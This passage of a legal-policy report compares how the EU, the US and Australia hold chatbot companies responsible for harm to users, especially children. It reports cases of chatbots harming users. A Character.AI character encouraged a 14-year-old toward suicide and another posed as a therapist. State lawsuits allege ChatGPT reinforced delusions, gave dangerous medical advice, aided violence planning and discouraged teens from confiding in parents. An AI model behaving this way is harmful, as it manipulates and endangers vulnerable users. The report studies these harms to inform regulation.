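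Cost is a more practical objection. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argues for designation, cites estimates for one large platform ranging from $150 million to €260 million a year. The lower figure comes from the research arm of CCIA, a technology trade group, and the higher from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Even the higher figure would be less than €2 a year for each of ChatGPT's European search users. Smaller rivals avoid these costs because the strictest tier applies only to services above the threshold.

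The duties could also delay new models in Europe, a possibility Figueiredo raised before the designation. OpenAI has to assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and a new model that behaves differently with vulnerable users could well qualify. But OpenAI does not need the Commission's permission to launch, so the delay would be the time a proper assessment takes, and a careful company would do much of that work anyway.

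### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act already covers the model, which is another possible objection. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice for these duties concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Bad dieting advice to a teenager does not obviously fit any of them. In The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface said that OpenAI already had risk-management duties under the AI Act but that the DSA "could widen the scope".

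EU legislators expected the DSA and the AI Act to overlap, and they gave the DSA priority. Under the AI Act's *Recital 118*, a model embedded in a designated search engine or platform is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. The company can then presume that it has met the matching duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The AI Act is therefore a poor reason to apply the DSA narrowly to a designated service. If OpenAI left conversations out of its DSA assessment, it would also find it harder to claim that the assessment satisfied the AI Act for the whole model.

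The recital fits Grok on X better than it fits ChatGPT. Grok is plainly a model embedded in a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding it. ChatGPT is a chatbot with a search tool embedded in it, and the recital may not have been written with that arrangement in mind.

Companion chatbots are the largest gap. A chatbot that never searches the web is not a search engine under the DSA, however many users it has, though it could be a platform if users publish characters on it. The AI Act requires providers to make clear that users are talking to an AI, and it bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But neither law requires the provider of an ordinary companion chatbot to assess how months of simulated friendship affect children.

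## How do the United States and Australia hold chatbot companies responsible?

American and Australian authorities have dealt with companion chatbots more directly than British and EU authorities have. The United States has no federal equivalent of the Online Safety Act or the DSA, so families and state attorneys general sue chatbot companies, and a few states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Australia has written chatbots into the rules under its existing online safety law.

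### Does Section 230 protect what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. When ChatGPT writes a sentence, OpenAI's model has at least partly created it, so the sentence does not seem to come from "another" provider.

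Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* reports that Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they opposed extending its legal shield to chatbots. Courts need not follow what legislators say decades after writing a law. But Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that year that the shield does not cover chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

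A company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's prompt. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* calls this the "remix" argument and says it should fail when a false claim existed nowhere until the chatbot made it. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that human writers also rearrange words they have seen before. The argument is more convincing when a chatbot repeats a website passage word for word. Searching the web can bring a chatbot under the British and EU laws, but in America it may help the company claim protection, because the answer then relays someone else's page.

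Courts do not appear to have settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. The closest rulings concern AI tools on social networks. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes three from the same federal court in California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it found that a platform might lose protection when its AI tools enhance or revise advertisements. *Bouck* is only a preliminary ruling, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, and does not bind other courts.

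Chatbot companies may doubt the defence themselves. In the best-known case about a chatbot's effect on a child, Character.AI, which runs a popular companion service, relied on a free speech argument instead, according to Fortune (2025).

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The case arose from the death that Ofcom mentioned in its 2024 letter. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. The order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) recounts the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually, and with one that posed as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His real therapist did not know about the app and blamed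 social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told one of the characters that he could "come home" to it. The character encouraged him to do so, and he died by suicide moments later.

Garcia sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

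The company answered that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of them. It invoked its users' right to receive speech and compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes that plenty of precedent supported the company, since courts had often dismissed suits blaming media companies for a minor's suicide.

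In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. Speech has to express something, and she drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool. Conway left the question open, saying only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage.

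*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, because a state that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would restrict what people can read, even though no human composed the answers. But protecting a chatbot's output as speech would not automatically defeat every claim about how a company built its app.

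Conway's ruling on product liability depended on that difference. Courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, so she allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, describes the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product, but the order does not decide that question.

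An app's design is hard to separate from its words, though, because a company designs a model partly by training it to say some things and refuse others. Suppose the 14-year-old dieter from earlier fell ill after following a chatbot's instructions for starving herself. Under Conway's approach, she could sue over a missing age check. Suing over the instructions would be harder because they look more like "ideas", unless a court accepts that failing to train the model to refuse was a design defect.

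Garcia and the companies settled in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

### What a lawsuit asks that a regulator does not

In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that a product's design was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Depending on the state, a court may consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the company could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless.

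A duty to assess risk, like the one in the DSA, applies before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can enforce it without tracing a particular injury to a particular feature. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide because suicides often have several causes. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and a jury would have had to decide how much the app contributed to them. But a lawsuit can compensate a family and force a company to hand over internal documents and chat logs, which outside researchers rarely see.

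State attorneys general avoid some of these problems by suing under consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and reports that Florida sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

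The states also say that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. This may be their strongest claim, because Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI could still answer the claims about what ChatGPT told people with the free speech defence that Character.AI used.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August, when the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of that version's protections did not work as intended. Lawsuits of this kind can change products, but they can take years. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures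 as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, in litigation that began in 2023.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots, and California was the first to add protections for minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations.

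The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, game characters that stick to the game, and some voice assistants. It does not mention ChatGPT, but its definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its marketing. The law probably covers ChatGPT, since people use it for much more than the excluded purposes.

An operator must

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled,
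- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service, and
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Users can ignore the reminders, whereas British ministers plan to make breaks compulsory. SB 243 does not require age checks, so an operator that never asks users their age may not know that they are minors, in which case these duties do not apply.

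Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that a chatbot attracts distressed users or that it detects distress well, so the figures will be hard to interpret.

A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the law would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. Child-safety groups supported that version, but an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it, and the final law has neither measure. Garcia (2025) argued for regulating design when she testified to the US Senate in September 2025. She objected to chatbots with a memory that builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids", a feature that a rule about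 suicide content would not cover.

Companies object that broad definitions cover useful general-purpose tools and that private lawsuits make every mistake expensive. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted a version of the first objection. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging disordered eating. He said the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. His worry was reasonable because no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful answer. A duty to test for such answers and reduce them would have been easier to meet.

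Congress has done less than the states. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. In 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. Neither bill appears to have become law.

Attempts to override state laws have not succeeded so far either. Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law that would override them but spare child safety protections. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 243 stands unless Congress or a court overturns it.

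### Australia's codes

Australia could regulate chatbots without deciding whether they are search engines or social networks, because its Online Safety Act 2021 has a broad category, "designated internet services", that includes most websites and apps. Industry bodies draft codes for each kind of service, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, makes them enforceable by registering them. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), six codes on material unsuitable for children were registered in September 2025 and would take effect on 9 March 2026.

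eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) applies to a service that lets users produce material with AI and can generate any of several restricted types, and it names companion chatbots as an example. The provider must assess the risk that Australian children will generate pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, severe violence or instructions for violence. It then has to act according to the result:

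- If the risk is high, it must check ages before giving access to the service or to the restricted material, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable.
- If the risk is moderate, it can either check ages or prevent the model from generating the material, in which case it must also test the model regularly and fix what it finds.

This choice gives companies a reason to make their models safer, because those that do may not need to check anyone's age. A service falls outside this category if its controls make the risk "immaterial". That is sensible in principle, but the company is the first to judge its own controls.

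The codes also cover chatbots built into other products. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires social networks to assess any companion chatbot feature they offer, so Australia avoids the British argument about whether replies from a network's own chatbot count as user content.

A company that disobeys a direction to comply with a code faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Small foreign companies may ignore the threat of a penalty. *Australia turns its AI crackdown on the gatekeepers* (2026) reports that eSafety was prepared to act against the app stores and search engines that lead people to these companies.

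### Have the Australian rules worked?

In October 2025, before the chatbot codes took effect, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children. It could seek penalties of up to A$825,000 a day from a company that did not answer. The answers, which eSafety published in March 2026, showed weak protections. All four companies relied mainly on users stating their own age or on app store ratings. Three did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a conversation, and two had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

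Character.AI then introduced age checks in Australia and removed open chat for under-18s, Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai began charging for access, and Nomi promised further age checks. eSafety called these changes positive, but some are weaker evidence of success than others. Chai's subscription requirement does not verify a user's age. Character.AI had announced in October 2025, while facing lawsuits in America, that it would end open chat for minors worldwide, so Australia was only partly responsible for that change.

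None of this shows whether children are safer. eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 8% had used an AI companion, which it estimates is equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally. There is no comparable figure from after the codes began. Under the code for designated internet services, eSafety can't demand a company's first compliance report until March 2027.

Australia went beyond the codes on 25 November 2026, when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. The Act requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue. The American ambassador said that "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and the opposition leader promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028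 election.

The objection about vagueness applies most clearly to an amendment from the lower house. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, it would require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. A regulator will find it harder to identify dependence than pornography. But the codes deal with types of material, so they would miss a simulated friendship that harmed a child without producing any of that material.

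### How the routes compare

| Route | Who must act | When | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability suits | An injured user or their family | After harm | Harm that comes from words alone, or that nobody can trace to a defect |
| Attorneys general's suits | A state | After release, but without waiting for a particular injury | Companies that have neither misled nor treated consumers unfairly |
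| SB 243 | The operator, with injured users able to sue | Before harm, through protocols and warnings | Customer service bots, limited game characters and some voice assistants |
| Australia's codes | The provider, under eSafety's supervision | Before harm, through risk assessment | Services with "immaterial" risk, and harms outside the listed types of material |

These routes differ more in the case of the 14-year-old dieter than they would in a case about suicide. SB 243 requires a protocol on self-harm but does not mention eating disorders, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover starvation advice. Australia's codes do restrict eating disorder material for under-18s, whether the chatbot searched the web, played a character another user had built or answered from its training. But she cannot get compensation under the codes. The new Act may allow her to seek it, since Children of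 the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) says the Act gives people a legal route when a company's breach of its duty harms them.
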